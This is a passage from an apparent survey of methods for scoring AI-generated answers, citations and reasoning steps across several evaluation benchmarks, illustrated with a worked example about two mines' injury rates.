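| Gemma-3-12B | 0.3 | 6.5 | 29.1 | 41.8 | 29.9 |
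| Gemma-4-31B | 7.8 | 23.5 | 27.3 | 42.8 | 44.5 |

Qwen3.5-27B's quotes clearly carry information about where the evidence is, because searching with them finds 19 percentage points more of it than searching with the question. Gemma-3-12B's quotes add less than one point, so nearly all of its result comes from the search model. For three of the models, searching with the question and answer works better than searching with the quotes. This helps a reader who wants support for an answer, but support found afterwards can't show what the model relied on. The program also returns a block for every quote, so it can match an invented quote to a plausible paragraph.

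Output format therefore explains much, but not all, of the failure among these open models. Even in the best case, about four in ten adequate answers still lacked adequate evidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results also show that a model can learn to give coordinates. But a strict rule can penalise a model for format alone. Qwen3-VL-30B produced a readable box in only a third of its responses, and Liu and colleagues found that the others usually described the location in words, such as a page number or a table name.

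Liu and colleagues then used an evidence score to train the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. A judge model graded the answer (*a*), the relevance of the evidence and its coverage, each from 0 to 5. The reward multiplied the answer grade by the sum of the two evidence grades, scaled so that the maximum was 1:

reward = (*a*/5) × (relevance + coverage)/10

Unlike the *SIN-Bench* average, this score gives no credit for a correct answer without evidence, or for perfect evidence with a worthless answer. Training raised the share of responses that passed the joint test from 22.4% to 33.8%. The model also learned to cite 4.6 regions per response instead of 2.1, and the share of its citations that matched reference evidence fell from 37.6% to 26.5%. When Liu and colleagues cut its citations back to the original number, its gain in finding crucial evidence disappeared. A separate judge model rated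 the trained model's evidence as more relevant overall, so the extra citations weren't just padding, but they give a reader about twice as many passages to check.

### Separate scores for answers and evidence

A benchmark can also keep the two scores separate. *GROUNDEDVDR* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests eight AI agents on 100 questions that require both a video and a web search. For each question, annotators listed the facts an agent needs from the video and the claims it needs from the web. A judge model checks how many of these the submitted evidence supports, and grades the answer separately.

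GPT-5.6 Sol answered 76 of the 100 questions correctly. On average, its evidence supported 37.6% of the required video facts and 32.0% of the required web claims. It supplied complete web evidence for only eight questions and none of the required web evidence for 39. At least 68 of its 76 right answers therefore lacked complete web evidence, and at least 15 had no required web evidence.

GPT-5.6 Sol did not necessarily guess all 68 times. Liang and colleagues had tried to remove questions that models could answer from memory, from the video alone or from the web alone. When they read right answers with incomplete evidence, they found that some agents had taken a valid route the annotators hadn't, while others had skipped a required step. Agents may also leave out evidence they used.

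Human experts had the same trouble to a lesser degree. They answered 90.0% of the questions correctly, and their evidence supported 77.2% of the video facts and 63.4% of the web claims. Either the experts didn't report everything they had found, or the lists include more than a careful person needs to answer the questions. A fair target for the agents is therefore probably well below 100%, though GPT-5.6 Sol's 32.0% is only about half the experts' 63.4%.

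### Five responses about the mines

The rules differ most on partial evidence and wrong answers. Suppose the reference evidence for the mine question consists of the four figures, each in its own table, and a system could give any of these five responses:

| Response | TREC strict | TREC lenient | FEVER | *SIN-Bench* | *CiteVQA* | *GROUNDEDVDR* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mine B", with no citation | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | answer 1, evidence 0 |
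| "Mine B", citing a page about safety training | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | answer 1, evidence 0 |
| "Mine B", citing only the two figures in Mine B's report | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.92 | 0 | answer 1, evidence 0.5 |
| "Mine A", citing all four figures | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | answer 0, evidence 1 |
| "Mine B", citing all four figures | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | answer 1, evidence 1 |

The rules need some adjustment to fit this question. TREC required a document with every answer, so the response without a citation counts as unsupported in the table. For FEVER, the question is reworded as the claim that Mine B had the higher rate. For *GROUNDEDVDR*, only the web evidence applies, because there is no video.

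A score of 0.92 is surprisingly high for a response that cites only one of the two reports. Matching is 1 because both cited figures are in the reference chain, and logic is 1 because they are in the right order. Precision is 1 and recall is 0.5, so relevance is 0.67. With full marks for the answer, the average is (1 + 1 + 0.67 + 1)/4 = 0.92. The response gets this credit for citing half of the evidence, even though Mine B's report alone can't show that Mine A had a lower rate.

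The *CiteVQA* rule gives the same response zero, because its recall of 0.5 is below the threshold and a competent judge model should rate one report as insufficient to settle the question. But a response that cited three of the four figures would have a recall of 0.75 and pass, even if the missing figure were the number of workers at Mine A, which a reader needs to calculate that mine's rate. Only the FEVER score and strict TREC scoring require all the evidence needed for the comparison.

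The strict rules also have a drawback, which is that they give zero to four different kinds of response. The system that cited one report needs to open another, and the one that answered "Mine A" from the right figures needs to fix its arithmetic. Anyone trying to improve the system would learn more from the two separate scores in the last column. A single strict score may be more useful for choosing between finished systems, because an average can be high even when a report is missing.

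### Evidence that the reference list missed

A system that answers "Mine B" and cites the regulator's table of injury rates gives good evidence, but not the four figures on the reference list. Its response fails the FEVER test, and under the *SIN-Bench* average it scores no higher than an answer with no evidence.

Reference lists miss a lot of valid evidence. FEVER's annotators were advised to spend no more than two or three minutes on each claim. To measure what they missed, Thorne and colleagues asked expert annotators to search all of Wikipedia for evidence on 1% of the claims, with no suggested time limit. The ordinary annotators had found only 72% of the evidence the experts found, although 95% of what they had listed was correct. For the claim "Akshay Kumar is an actor", one expert added 34 sentences, most of them about films he had appeared in. A system that cites one of those sentences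 has good evidence but gets no credit if the reference list doesn't include that sentence.

Thorne and colleagues examined 961 of the baseline's failed responses and found that 210 contained new evidence that was not on the annotators' lists. In 274, the label was right and only the evidence had failed. Even if all 210 were among those 274, the other 64 would still have had the right label without valid evidence. Incomplete lists could therefore account for a large part of the gap between 50.91% and 31.87%, but not all of it.

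One remedy is to check the evidence that systems return. After the FEVER competition, volunteers from the teams and three of the organisers reviewed evidence from the entries. By the time Thorne and colleagues reported the results, the reviewers had covered 618 claims, found 308 new evidence sets, and identified 87 claims labelled "not enough info" that could be supported or refuted. These numbers don't give a general error rate, because the reviewers mostly looked at claims that many systems had failed. The review also has to continue as new systems find new evidence, and an early entrant could lose marks for evidence that a later one gets credit for.

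Another remedy is to stop penalising additional evidence. FEVEROUS, a later fact-checking benchmark that includes tables as well as text, leaves precision out of its score because precision counts a system's good citations as errors when the annotators have missed valid evidence. Instead, it limits how much evidence a system can submit, so that a system can't pass by returning everything it has read. Leaving out precision protects a system that cites the regulator's table as well as the four figures, but not one that cites only the table, because that response still lacks a complete listed set.

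The relevance grade in *CiteVQA* is more flexible, since a judge model can accept any region that supports the answer. At least 7% of GPT-5.4's responses passed only because of this grade. Its average recall was 31.0%, so at most 52% of its responses could have reached the recall threshold of 0.6, yet 59.0% passed. The relevance grade makes the score less dependent on the list but more dependent on the judge model, which can also make mistakes.

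Liang and colleagues list required claims instead of sources, so any reliable page that establishes a claim counts. For the claim that Mine B had ten injuries, a system can cite the annual report, a newspaper or the regulator. But the list can still depend on a particular route to the answer. The regulator's table gives the rates of 3% and 4% without the numbers of injuries and workers, so it establishes none of the four required claims, even though it settles the question. The annotators would have to add the two published rates as an alternative set of claims, which they can do only if they know about the table or notice it in a system's response.

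## Gates, weights and penalties in research reports

The mine question has one short answer, but a safety inspector might ask for a full report on the two mines, covering their injury rates, the likely causes and what to inspect first. Such a report could make thirty claims, some with good citations, some with bad ones and some with none. *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for AI-written research reports, checks both cited and uncited claims and combines the results with scores on a rubric of 101 items. Any such benchmark needs a rule for how much one weak piece of evidence should lower a report's score. Its designers can stop giving credit once a stage fails, add up weighted points, or subtract points for faulty citations.

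### Gates in sequence

*HiEviDR-Bench* (Sun, Peng and colleagues, 2026) puts a series of gates between the evidence and the final answer. Each of its 2,000 questions comes with an evidence graph, whose arrows lead from pieces of evidence to intermediate claims and then to a single conclusion. The seven-link chain for the mine question would make a graph of seven nodes, about the size of an easy question. Hard questions have 9 to 17 nodes and up to four layers of reasoning.

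The system under test writes an illustrated report, which earns up to 20 points for each of five things:

- Report quality covers clarity, breadth, depth, repetition, grounding and the use of images.
- Traceability measures how well the report uses the reference evidence and avoids irrelevant material.
- The citation score measures how accurately and consistently the report cites the reference evidence.
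- The claim score measures how well the report covers the intermediate claims in the graph.
- The answer score compares the report's answer with the reference answer.

The first two scores count regardless of the later ones. The other three have gates. A report that fails on citations gets zero for its claims and its answer, and one that fails on claims gets zero for its answer. Sun and colleagues use the gates to find where a chain first breaks and to save the cost of running a judge model past that point.

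Sixteen models wrote reports in two settings. In one, the model received a single batch of sources. In the other, it planned its research and could refine its searches over three rounds. The table gives the lowest and highest averages for any model in either setting, separately for questions based on Wikipedia and those based on research papers.

| Score, out of 20 | Lowest average | Highest average |
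|---|---|---|
| Report quality | 17.5 | 19.8 |
| Traceability | 5.1 | 9.9 |
| Citations | 1.8 | 9.2 |
| Claims | 1.3 | 5.4 |
| Answer | 0.3 | 2.9 |

Report quality scores are close to the maximum for every model, partly because the judge sees only the report when it assigns them. It can detect a missing citation, but not that a cited source is about something else. Since no gate applies, a fluent report keeps these points however bad its evidence is. Although the benchmark was designed to reward the use of evidence, report quality accounted for about half of the points earned by both the best and worst models overall: 19 of 41.2 for Grok-4.5 and 18 of 31.0 for MiniCPM-V-4.5, on a 100-point scale.

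The very low answer scores are a poor measure of answer quality because only 3.80% to 11.50% of reports passed the answer gate, depending on the model and setting. If no other reports earned answer points, even perfect answers would average at most 2.3 out of 20. Grok-4.5, the best model on this score, averaged about 2.1 across the two kinds of question. Under the same assumption, its reports that passed the gate must have averaged at least 17.9.

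Sun and colleagues conclude that the main difficulties are finding the crucial evidence and building claims from it, and that the final answer is not necessarily the hardest step. Most reports did fail early, but their answers were then never scored, so the results don't show how many were right. Some models may have answered from memory or used good sources from outside the graph. The judge has instructions to ignore such sources, so a report that relied on the regulator's table of injury rates could fail at the citation gate. Each added gate also gives the judge another chance to reject a sound report by mistake.

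For the claim gate, the judge receives the reference claims and the report, but not the evidence, and rates how fully and clearly the report discusses each claim. A report could state that Mine A's rate was 3% and score well without showing where that figure came from.

### Weights on the evidence

Graders can't draw an evidence graph in advance for a finding they don't expect. *TruthInsightBench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives agents the data from 40 published studies in ten scientific fields, along with a neutral research goal, but hides the studies' conclusions. The agents report whatever they discover, and a judge model scores each discovery on 29 items in six groups, awarding all, half or none of each item's points. With few exceptions, the judge counts only tests that the agent actually ran.

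| What the items cover | Points | Share earned by the four agents |
|---|---|---|
| Auditability: whether a reader can trace the claim back through the analysis to the data | 45 | 78–81% |
| Robustness: whether the result survives changes in the sample or method | 15 | 9–14% |
| Control testing: whether the agent ruled out simpler explanations and artifacts | 15 | 11–16% |
| Generalisation: whether the result holds in independent data | 10 | under 1% |
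| Novelty: whether the claim adds to earlier literature | 10 | 83–87% |
| Falsifiability: whether the claim specifies what would overturn it | 5 | 29–33% |

The score for a task is

score = 0.6 × *S*₁ + 0.2 × *S*₂ + bonuses − penalty

*S*₁ and *S*₂ are the scores of the agent's best two distinct discoveries, each out of 100. Together they contribute up to 80 points. The agent can earn up to 10 bonus points for the number of discoveries that score at least 40, and up to 10 more for matching two findings from the original study. It loses 5 points for each claim that its own results or a recalculation clearly contradict, with a maximum loss of 10.

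An agent that misses the published result therefore loses at most 10 points. A benchmark for single answers might make that result a gate, but Yang and colleagues give several reasons not to. A gate would deny credit for a well-supported finding that the original researchers never made, including a null result or a counterexample. Giving the published result a large weight would reward an agent for reaching the right conclusion without making a case for it. Experts would also have to write and check an answer key for each new study, which is too slow if developers want to test and improve their agents automatically. These reasons are good when the task is discovery, but they matter less to an inspector who wants to know which of two rates is higher.

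A drawback of weights is that points for one criterion can make up for a complete lack of another. Suppose an agent makes two discoveries that earn full marks for auditability and novelty and nothing for anything else. Each scores 55, and together they contribute 0.8 × 55 = 44 points to the task score. The four agents that Yang and colleagues tested averaged between 43.3 and 44.6 on this part. The breakdown shows that the agents kept careful records but did very little testing, though their totals after bonuses and penalties, between 58.4 and 60.3, might suggest moderately good science.

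In one chemistry task, the data contain spikes that look like a new physical resonance but could be an artifact of interpolation, the method used to fill in values between measurements. An agent can find out by trying another interpolation method and checking whether the spikes remain. Agents rarely run such controls, yet all four scored between 50.9 and 59.9 on this task, not far below their usual averages.

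An entirely invented finding would earn few points, because the auditability items require the agent's results to support its claim. But a second, weakly supported discovery can still add points, and it loses none unless the results clearly contradict it. Agents therefore have a reason to include doubtful claims.

The benchmark showed no reliable difference between the four agents. They all used the same language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and ran each task once, so this result doesn't show that weighted scores distinguish poorly between systems. Yang and colleagues also used a single judge model and had not yet compared its scores with human experts' scores.

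### Penalties for faulty citations

*EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) tests agents on 65 clinical questions drawn from 50 recent Cochrane reviews, which are systematic summaries of medical research. In the main test, an agent searches two databases of medical papers and may find the review itself. The agent then reports what the treatment does, how certain the evidence is and what harms the studies found.

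A judge model awards 3 points for the direction of the effect, 2 for its size, up to 4 for describing its certainty, 2 for citing at least two relevant sources and 1 for the harms. That makes 12 points, or 10 or 11 for questions where some of these items don't apply. The agent then loses points for certain faults:

- 6 for citing a source that it never retrieved
- 4 for citing an irrelevant source as support
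- 3 for overstating the certainty by more than one level, or presenting the effect as proven
- 3 for recommending treatment for a particular patient or giving advice outside the question
- 2 for refusing to answer

score = max(0, points earned − points deducted) / points available

Gumus counts a score below 0.6 as a failure. An otherwise perfect answer that cites one unretrieved source scores (12 − 6)/12 = 0.5 and fails. With only 10 or 11 points available, it would score even lower. The 6-point deduction is therefore a gate in practice, since nothing else in the answer can make up for it. An otherwise perfect answer with one irrelevant source passes with (12 − 4)/12 = 0.67, but if it loses one more point, it fails with 0.58.

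The agents submitted 769 answers in the main test and had read the relevant review for 639 of them. Only 15 of those 639 answers failed. All 15 lost points for faulty citations and would have passed without those deductions. When agents never retrieved the review, 34 of 114 answers failed, and most of the failed answers that Gumus examined in detail relied on older or other sources.

Across the whole study, ten answers contained an identifier that the agent had not retrieved, and eight of these were typing slips in the identifier of a paper it had retrieved. Only one identifier didn't exist and didn't resemble a retrieved one. All ten answers failed, and nine would otherwise have passed. A slip matters because the reader can't follow the citation, and two of the slips led to a different real paper. But fixing a digit is much easier than replacing a source that doesn't exist, and Gumus asks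 whether the two errors should carry the same penalty.

With the deduction for irrelevant sources, the problem is that judges disagree about what counts as irrelevant. The main judge applied it to 29 answers, 12 of which failed solely because of it. In 18 of the 29 cases, according to the judge's own explanation, the answer had described the source as indirect or as background. On a set of 169 answers, the main judge applied the deduction to 1%, a second judge model to 43% and a third to 5%.

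That was enough to change the rankings. In the main test, the main judge's scores didn't differ enough to rank any agent above another, but the second judge's scores separated three pairs of agents. When Gumus left out this one deduction, neither judge's scores separated any pair.

Some answers with serious faults in their content passed. In a version of the test that hid the review, one answer described the evidence as high-certainty, although the review found the effect very uncertain. Further down, the same answer rated the certainty low to very low. The judge accepted the later statement, and the answer scored 0.75. In the main test, 114 of the 639 answers based on the review (18%) worded the effect more strongly than the evidence allowed. The rubric normally deducts one point for that and six for a mistyped identifier. A doctor might prefer to swap those deductions. Gumus drafted the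 rubrics alone, and physicians had not finished reviewing them.

### One report under three rules

Suppose an AI system writes a report about the two mines. It gets all four figures, both rates and the conclusion right. But it mistypes the identifier of the document with Mine A's workforce figure, so the link leads to a report on another mine. It also suggests that night shifts explain Mine B's higher rate, but offers only weak evidence.

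The three rules need some assumptions to fit this example:

- **Gates.** The citation gate requires all four citations to be right. With three of the four correct, the report gets 15 out of 20 for traceability and 15 for citations. The night-shift explanation costs it one point for report quality.
- **Weights.** The comparison of rates earns 45 for auditability and 10 for novelty, less 5 for the mistyped identifier. The night-shift explanation earns 30 in total. The comparison also matches one of the two hidden findings, which is worth a bonus of 5, and scores above 40, which is worth another 4.
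- **Penalties.** The report earns all 12 available points before deductions. The night-shift explanation is not on the rubric.

| Version of the report | Gates, out of 100 | Weights, out of 100 | Penalties, out of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 49 | 45 | 0.50 (fails) |
| With the identifier corrected | 99 | 48 | 1.00 (passes) |
| With the identifier corrected and the night-shift explanation removed | 100 | 42 | 1.00 (passes) |

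The gated score of 49 is 19 + 15 + 15 + 0 + 0. Correcting the identifier doubles it, because the claims and the answer, which were already correct, now count. Someone who saw only the original scores might try to fix the system's arithmetic instead of the identifier.

Under the weighted rule, the mistyped identifier lowers the score by only three points. But removing the weakly supported explanation lowers it from 48 to 42, because the explanation earned 0.2 × 30 = 6 points as the second-best discovery. The penalty rule rejects the original report because of the mistyped identifier, then gives the corrected version full marks whether or not it includes the weakly supported explanation, which an inspector might rely on to change the night shifts.

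### Matching the rule to the decision

To diagnose a failure, a developer needs to know which stage failed first, and a sequence of gates records this directly. But the developer should still score the later stages instead of setting them to zero. The mines report would then show a failure on citations and full marks for its claims and answer, so the developer would know that only the citations need fixing. The extra scoring means more work for the judge model, but that usually costs less than a developer's time.

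Weights are better for ranking systems, because a small fault has a small effect and every part of the report counts. The weights should reflect what the user needs, and a ranking should include the separate scores so that a well-documented but untested claim isn't mistaken for a well-tested one. It would also help to give a second discovery no credit until it meets a minimum standard. Yang and colleagues already apply such a minimum to one of their bonuses, but not to the 20 points that depend on the second discovery.

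When a hospital or a mine inspectorate is deciding whether to release a system, good average scores don't make up for an invented source in a report that someone will act on. Penalties with a pass mark suit this decision if their size reflects the likely harm and graders can apply them consistently. A program can reliably check whether an agent retrieved a source, and a further check could distinguish typing errors from invented sources. Graders don't yet apply the deduction for irrelevant sources consistently enough for this use, since one judge applies it to 1% of answers and another to 43%.

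## Grading every step of the reasoning

A system can cite all four mine figures correctly and still wrongly answer "Mine A" because it compares only the raw injury counts, 12 and 10. Advocates of step grading conclude that good sources are not enough, because each inference between the sources and the answer must also be valid. A bad inference doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. If the system also misreads the 12 as a 2, comparing raw counts gives the correct answer, "Mine B", and the system gets full marks for its answer and for citing the right pages.

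### Four ways for a step to fail

The mine question can illustrate four kinds of faulty step:

- A step can be false, such as "Mine A had 21 injuries" when the report gives 12.
- It can fail to follow from earlier steps. Mine A did have more injuries, but that doesn't mean it had the higher rate.
- It can be irrelevant. Mine A may have appointed a new safety director in March, but the calculation doesn't need that fact.
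- It can be missing, as when a system works out 4% for Mine B and declares it the higher rate without ever working out Mine A's.

A grader can catch a false figure by looking it up. Catching a bad inference requires comparing the step with earlier ones, and catching a missing step requires noticing something that isn't written down.

Researchers differ on whether an irrelevant step counts as an error. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists bad calculations, invalid deductions, misapplied concepts and missing justifications as errors, but not true remarks that lead nowhere. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), labellers marked a step positive if it was correct and made progress, neutral if it was correct and easy to check but made no progress, and negative otherwise.

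*SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026) counts irrelevance as an error. It sorts faulty steps in answers drawn from several documents into ten types. Four are kinds of wasted effort: continuing after reaching the answer, writing a step that does nothing, going off topic and repeating an earlier step. Four involve the sources: using a fact that isn't in them, skipping a link, overlooking a needed fact and contradicting the text. The other two are an invalid inference and a wrong conclusion.

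### Splitting, labelling and matching

Grading each step requires deciding where it ends. Lightman and colleagues trained their model to put every step on a new line. Zheng and colleagues used solutions from 12 models. Some of these models broke their text into fragments and others wrote long paragraphs, so Zheng's team had a language model redo the breaks between steps. This altered the content of fewer than 0.5% of solutions, and the team dropped any whose final answer changed.

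Graders usually look for the earliest error. One *ProcessBench* problem asks for a whole number *n* between 0 and 180 such that cos *n*° = cos 568°. The solution correctly subtracts a full turn to get cos 208°. It then claims that cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which has the wrong sign, and arrives at cos 28° instead of cos 152°. The label for this solution is the number of the step that contains the false identity. A solution without errors gets the label −1.

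Labelling stops at the first error because later steps are hard to judge. If a solution calculates *x* = 2 when it should be *x* = 3, the algebra that follows may be valid but use the wrong number. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) warns that a single wrong assertion can make a whole proof unsound even if the other steps are locally valid.

Even experts struggle with this task. Zheng and colleagues sent each solution to three people with doctoral-level mathematical expertise, and to as many as five if the first three disagreed. They discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because no three people agreed on a label. A model can also pick the right step for the wrong reason. In an example from *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a model correctly located the error in a problem about handshakes, but its correction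 gave 22 handshakes instead of 12. That study therefore gives credit only if the model also supplies a correction that leads to a valid solution.

Graders can instead match a solution to a reference. For each of its 150 problems, *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* has a list of two to ten assertions that a solution needs. Three human annotators used these lists to score solutions out of 10:

score = 7 × (reference steps covered / all reference steps) + 3 if the answer is right − deductions

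The deductions are up to one point each for repetition, an early error and a lack of rigour. A right answer that covers none of the reference steps earns at most 3 points, and a wrong answer that covers all of them can earn 7.

### One score from four steps

A grader that scores each step must then combine the scores. Suppose three solutions to the mine question each have four steps: read the figures, calculate Mine A's rate, calculate Mine B's rate and compare the two. A model estimates the probability that each step is right, taking the earlier steps as given.

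| Solution | Read | Rate A | Rate B | Compare | Minimum | Product | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.400 | 0.388 | **0.843** |
| Y | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | **0.700** | 0.240 | 0.700 |
| Z | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.600 | **0.437** | 0.825 |

Each method gives a different winner. X has the highest mean, although its comparison is more likely to be wrong than right. Y has the highest minimum because it has no very weak step, but it has only a 24% chance of being right throughout. Z has the highest product, which means it has the best chance of containing no error.

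People usually want to know that chance when they assess a deductive argument, and Lightman and colleagues used it as their solution score. They tried both the product and the minimum of the step scores, counting neutral steps as good or as bad in each case. They got the best results from the product when they counted neutral steps as good.

The product falls as a solution gets longer. Four steps at 0.95 each give 0.81, and 20 such steps give 0.36, even if the longer solution only spells out the same argument in more detail. Padding can also raise the mean. If X included four more obviously true lines, its mean would rise from 0.84 to 0.92, but its comparison would be as doubtful as before. Neither kind of padding changes the minimum.

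Averaging step scores also makes models look more alike. When *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* averaged the step labels from a trained grader, the weakest of 14 models earned 77% of the top score. On the benchmark's other score, which deducts points for an early error and for unusual length, the weakest model was about 52% below the best. Applying the same deductions to the trained grader's averages raised their correlation with human scores from 0.604 to 0.633.

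Some graders need to locate the first error rather than give a score. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) estimates whether the solution is valid up to each step, and places the error where the estimate first falls below 0.5. If we use the running product as that estimate, the rule finds an error at the last step of solution X, the second step of Y and the third step of Z. Applying the same cut-off to each step score separately would find an error only in X.

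### Right answers with bad steps

Lightman and colleagues collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to competition mathematics problems and used them to train a model to score steps. The model then chose one of many solutions to each of 500 test problems, and 78.2% of its choices had the right final answer. This result strongly supports using step labels as training data, but it doesn't show how often the chosen solutions had bad steps, because the test checked only the final answers.

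A year later, Zheng and colleagues provided that kind of evidence in *ProcessBench*. Among solutions with correct final answers, experts found errors in 3.5% for grade-school problems, 18.8% for a set of competition problems, and 32.2% and 51.8% for two sets of olympiad-level problems. The solutions came from open models of 2024, so these rates don't describe current systems. The labels are also least certain for the hardest set, where the first three experts agreed on only 47.8% of the faulty solutions that stayed in the benchmark.

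The test has become much easier for newer models. The best model in 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini, scored 87.9 for locating errors, on a scale that combines accuracy on faulty and on correct solutions. By the end of 2025, Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *OPV*, found that most models with long written reasoning scored above 90 when they only had to detect whether a solution contained an error. Locating the exact step was harder, with a best score of 80.3. Wu and colleagues concluded that the test's errors were too elementary to represent the ones newer models make.

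They also examined a large training set whose makers had kept only solutions with correct final answers. Their grader checked 674,000 of its mathematics entries eight times each and flagged 53,700 at least six times. Human experts agreed with 44 of 50 sampled flags, which suggests that about 7% of the entries checked had faulty reasoning or another serious problem. In 19 of the 50 sampled entries, the model had altered the problem or added a false condition but still got the expected answer.

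The share was similar in *Unmasking Reasoning Processes*, where the 66 low-scoring right answers out of 996 (6.63%) had process scores of 3 or less out of 10. The paper calls these "lucky guesses". The score doesn't come from the annotators' 7-plus-3 rubric but from an automatic formula:

score = 10 × (share of steps that are valid) − length deduction − first-error deduction

The length deduction is at most 3 points and applies when a solution has more or fewer steps than the reference. The first-error deduction is at most 5 points and is largest when the error comes early. Suppose the reference has five steps and a system writes ten, the first wrong and the other nine valid. Its score is 9 − 3 − 5 = 1. The system could have corrected its first error and then reasoned soundly to the answer, but its solution would still count as a lucky guess. Some of the 66 may therefore have adequate reasoning,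 so the figure is better evidence of low process scores than of guessing.

Proofs have to be graded step by step because the argument is the answer. The 2025 benchmark *Hard2Verify* contains 200 proofs that leading AI models wrote for 80 olympiad-level and Putnam competition problems. According to *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), the benchmark labels every step as right or wrong, so researchers can measure what share of the faulty steps a grader finds and what share of its objections are justified.

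*Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Kohli, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested newer judge models on 100 of these proofs. DeepSeek V4-Flash had the best balance, accepting 75% of the sound steps and catching 70% of the faulty ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted 97% of the sound steps but caught only 46% of the faulty ones.

Judges can do better on whole proofs, where any one error is enough to reject the proof. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), a model that read each proof as a whole caught eight of ten invalid ones. The two it missed presented false claims from unfamiliar mathematics in a rigorous-looking format. *AdvancedMathBench* (July 2026) reported that leading models still struggled to write rigorous proofs at doctoral level and missed critical errors in the proofs they checked. It also found that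 skill at checking proofs did not rise with skill at writing them, so a developer can't assume that the model that writes the best proofs will also grade them best.

### Sound links in a broken chain

A response can fail to connect its statements even when each one is true and well cited. *Beyond Factual Accuracy* (Yan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about who owns the record label of the guitarist on the *Top Gun* theme. One response states that Steve Stevens played guitar on the theme, that he released the album *Atomic Playboys*, and that Warner Bros. Records is a subsidiary of Warner Music Group. It then answers "Warner Music Group", although none of its statements connects Stevens to Warner Bros. Records.

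Their method, LogicScore, looks for such gaps by borrowing the form of a Horn rule, an if-then rule with one conclusion. Here the rule would be: if the guitarist on the theme was Stevens, and Stevens's label was Warner Bros. Records, and the owner of Warner Bros. Records was Warner Music Group, then the answer is Warner Music Group. LogicScore checks backwards from the conclusion:

1. A language model breaks the response into single statements and reduces each to two entities and a relation, such as "Warner Bros. Records – subsidiary of – Warner Music Group".
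2. The search starts from the reference answer and finds a statement that mentions it.
3. It takes the other entity in that statement, here Warner Bros. Records, and looks for a further statement that mentions it.
4. It repeats this until it reaches an entity from the question, such as the *Top Gun* theme, or runs out of statements.

In the example, the search finds no complete path, so the response scores 0 for completeness, but it would score 1 with the missing link. The search only requires neighbouring statements to share an entity, so even a statement that Stevens had once turned down a contract with Warner Bros. Records would complete the path. Yan and colleagues therefore say that a recovered path is not a formal proof.

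LogicScore also suits only questions whose steps form a single line, and the tests used only such questions. In the mines example, the search would start from Mine B, which the question already names, and could succeed without reaching Mine A.

A second measure divides the number of statements on the path by the number in the whole response. The paper calls this essentiality, though an earlier version called it conciseness. Gemini 3 Pro scored 92.85% for citation precision but only 35.11% for essentiality, according to the paper's introduction. Its essentiality scores in the detailed results for the three question sets are higher, at 39.0%, 39.7% and 53.9%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

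A response without a complete path scores zero on this measure, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a response is wordy. On MuSiQue, the hardest of the three sets, LogicScore found a path in 59.2% of Gemini 3 Pro's responses, and the average essentiality was 39.0%. So in the responses with a path, about two-thirds of the statements were on it (39.0/59.2). On HotpotQA, another of the sets, the share was about half. Much of the low score on MuSiQue comes from gaps in the chains, or from gaps the language model created when it broke up the response.

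Irrelevant statements don't make an argument invalid. If the four mine figures entail that Mine B had the higher rate, they still do after the system adds that Mine A opened in 1962. But extra statements take time to read, and they may lead a model to make errors while it is still working. Kwon and colleagues trained a verifier that sends faulty steps back for revision, and it raised the average accuracy of five models from 76.7% to 85.6%. When they left the four kinds of wasted effort out of its training, accuracy fell by 1.0 to 2.5 points for the three models they retested. This is a reason to discourage irrelevant steps, but a grader should score them separately from gaps, because only a gap leaves the argument incomplete.

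### Proofs that a program can check

Mathematicians can remove nearly all doubt about individual steps by writing a formal proof, in which every line must follow by an explicit rule. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) gives a short example proof that A → (B → A) holds for any propositions A and B. The proof assumes A and then B. A still holds because it was the first assumption, so the implication introduction rule gives B → A. Applying the rule again gives the full formula. A program can check each line against the rule without interpreting A or B.

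Lean is a language for writing proofs that a program can check. In November 2026, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The program determines whether each inference in a Lean proof is valid, regardless of whether a person or a model wrote it or how unusual the approach is.

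People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what they meant. In Lean, for example, dividing one natural number by another rounds down, so 12/400 and 10/250 both come to 0. Someone who wrote the mine question with natural numbers could get a valid proof that the two mines had equal injury rates.

Prose with citations has no such checker. A program can confirm that 4% is more than 3%, but somebody has to judge whether both reports define an injury in the same way and whether "workers" includes contractors, and no fixed list of rules covers those judgements. Much ordinary reasoning also aims at less than proof. Night shifts may be a plausible explanation for Mine B's higher rate even though the evidence doesn't prove it, so graders have to decide how much support short of proof is enough.

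Kohli and colleagues show that judge models can do worse on this kind of reasoning than on proofs. Doctors labelled 305 pieces of AI-written reasoning about 40 real cases in children's urology. DeepSeek V4-Flash caught 28% of the problematic statements, compared with 70% of the faulty steps in the olympiad proofs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 41%, not much less than in the proofs. Part of the drop may be due to labelling, since the doctors counted some hedged and partly true statements as problematic.

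Kohli and colleagues tried to improve on this by checking how the statements connect. A language model labels whether earlier statements entail a later one or make it plausible, and a program traces each statement back to the facts of the case. A statement is "supported" if everything it relies on traces back to those facts, "unsupported" if some of it doesn't, and an "orphan" if nothing earlier supports it. Orphans and unsupported steps were about equally common in the proofs, but orphans were four to seven times as common in the clinical reasoning, because the model often made plausible claims without tying them to the case.

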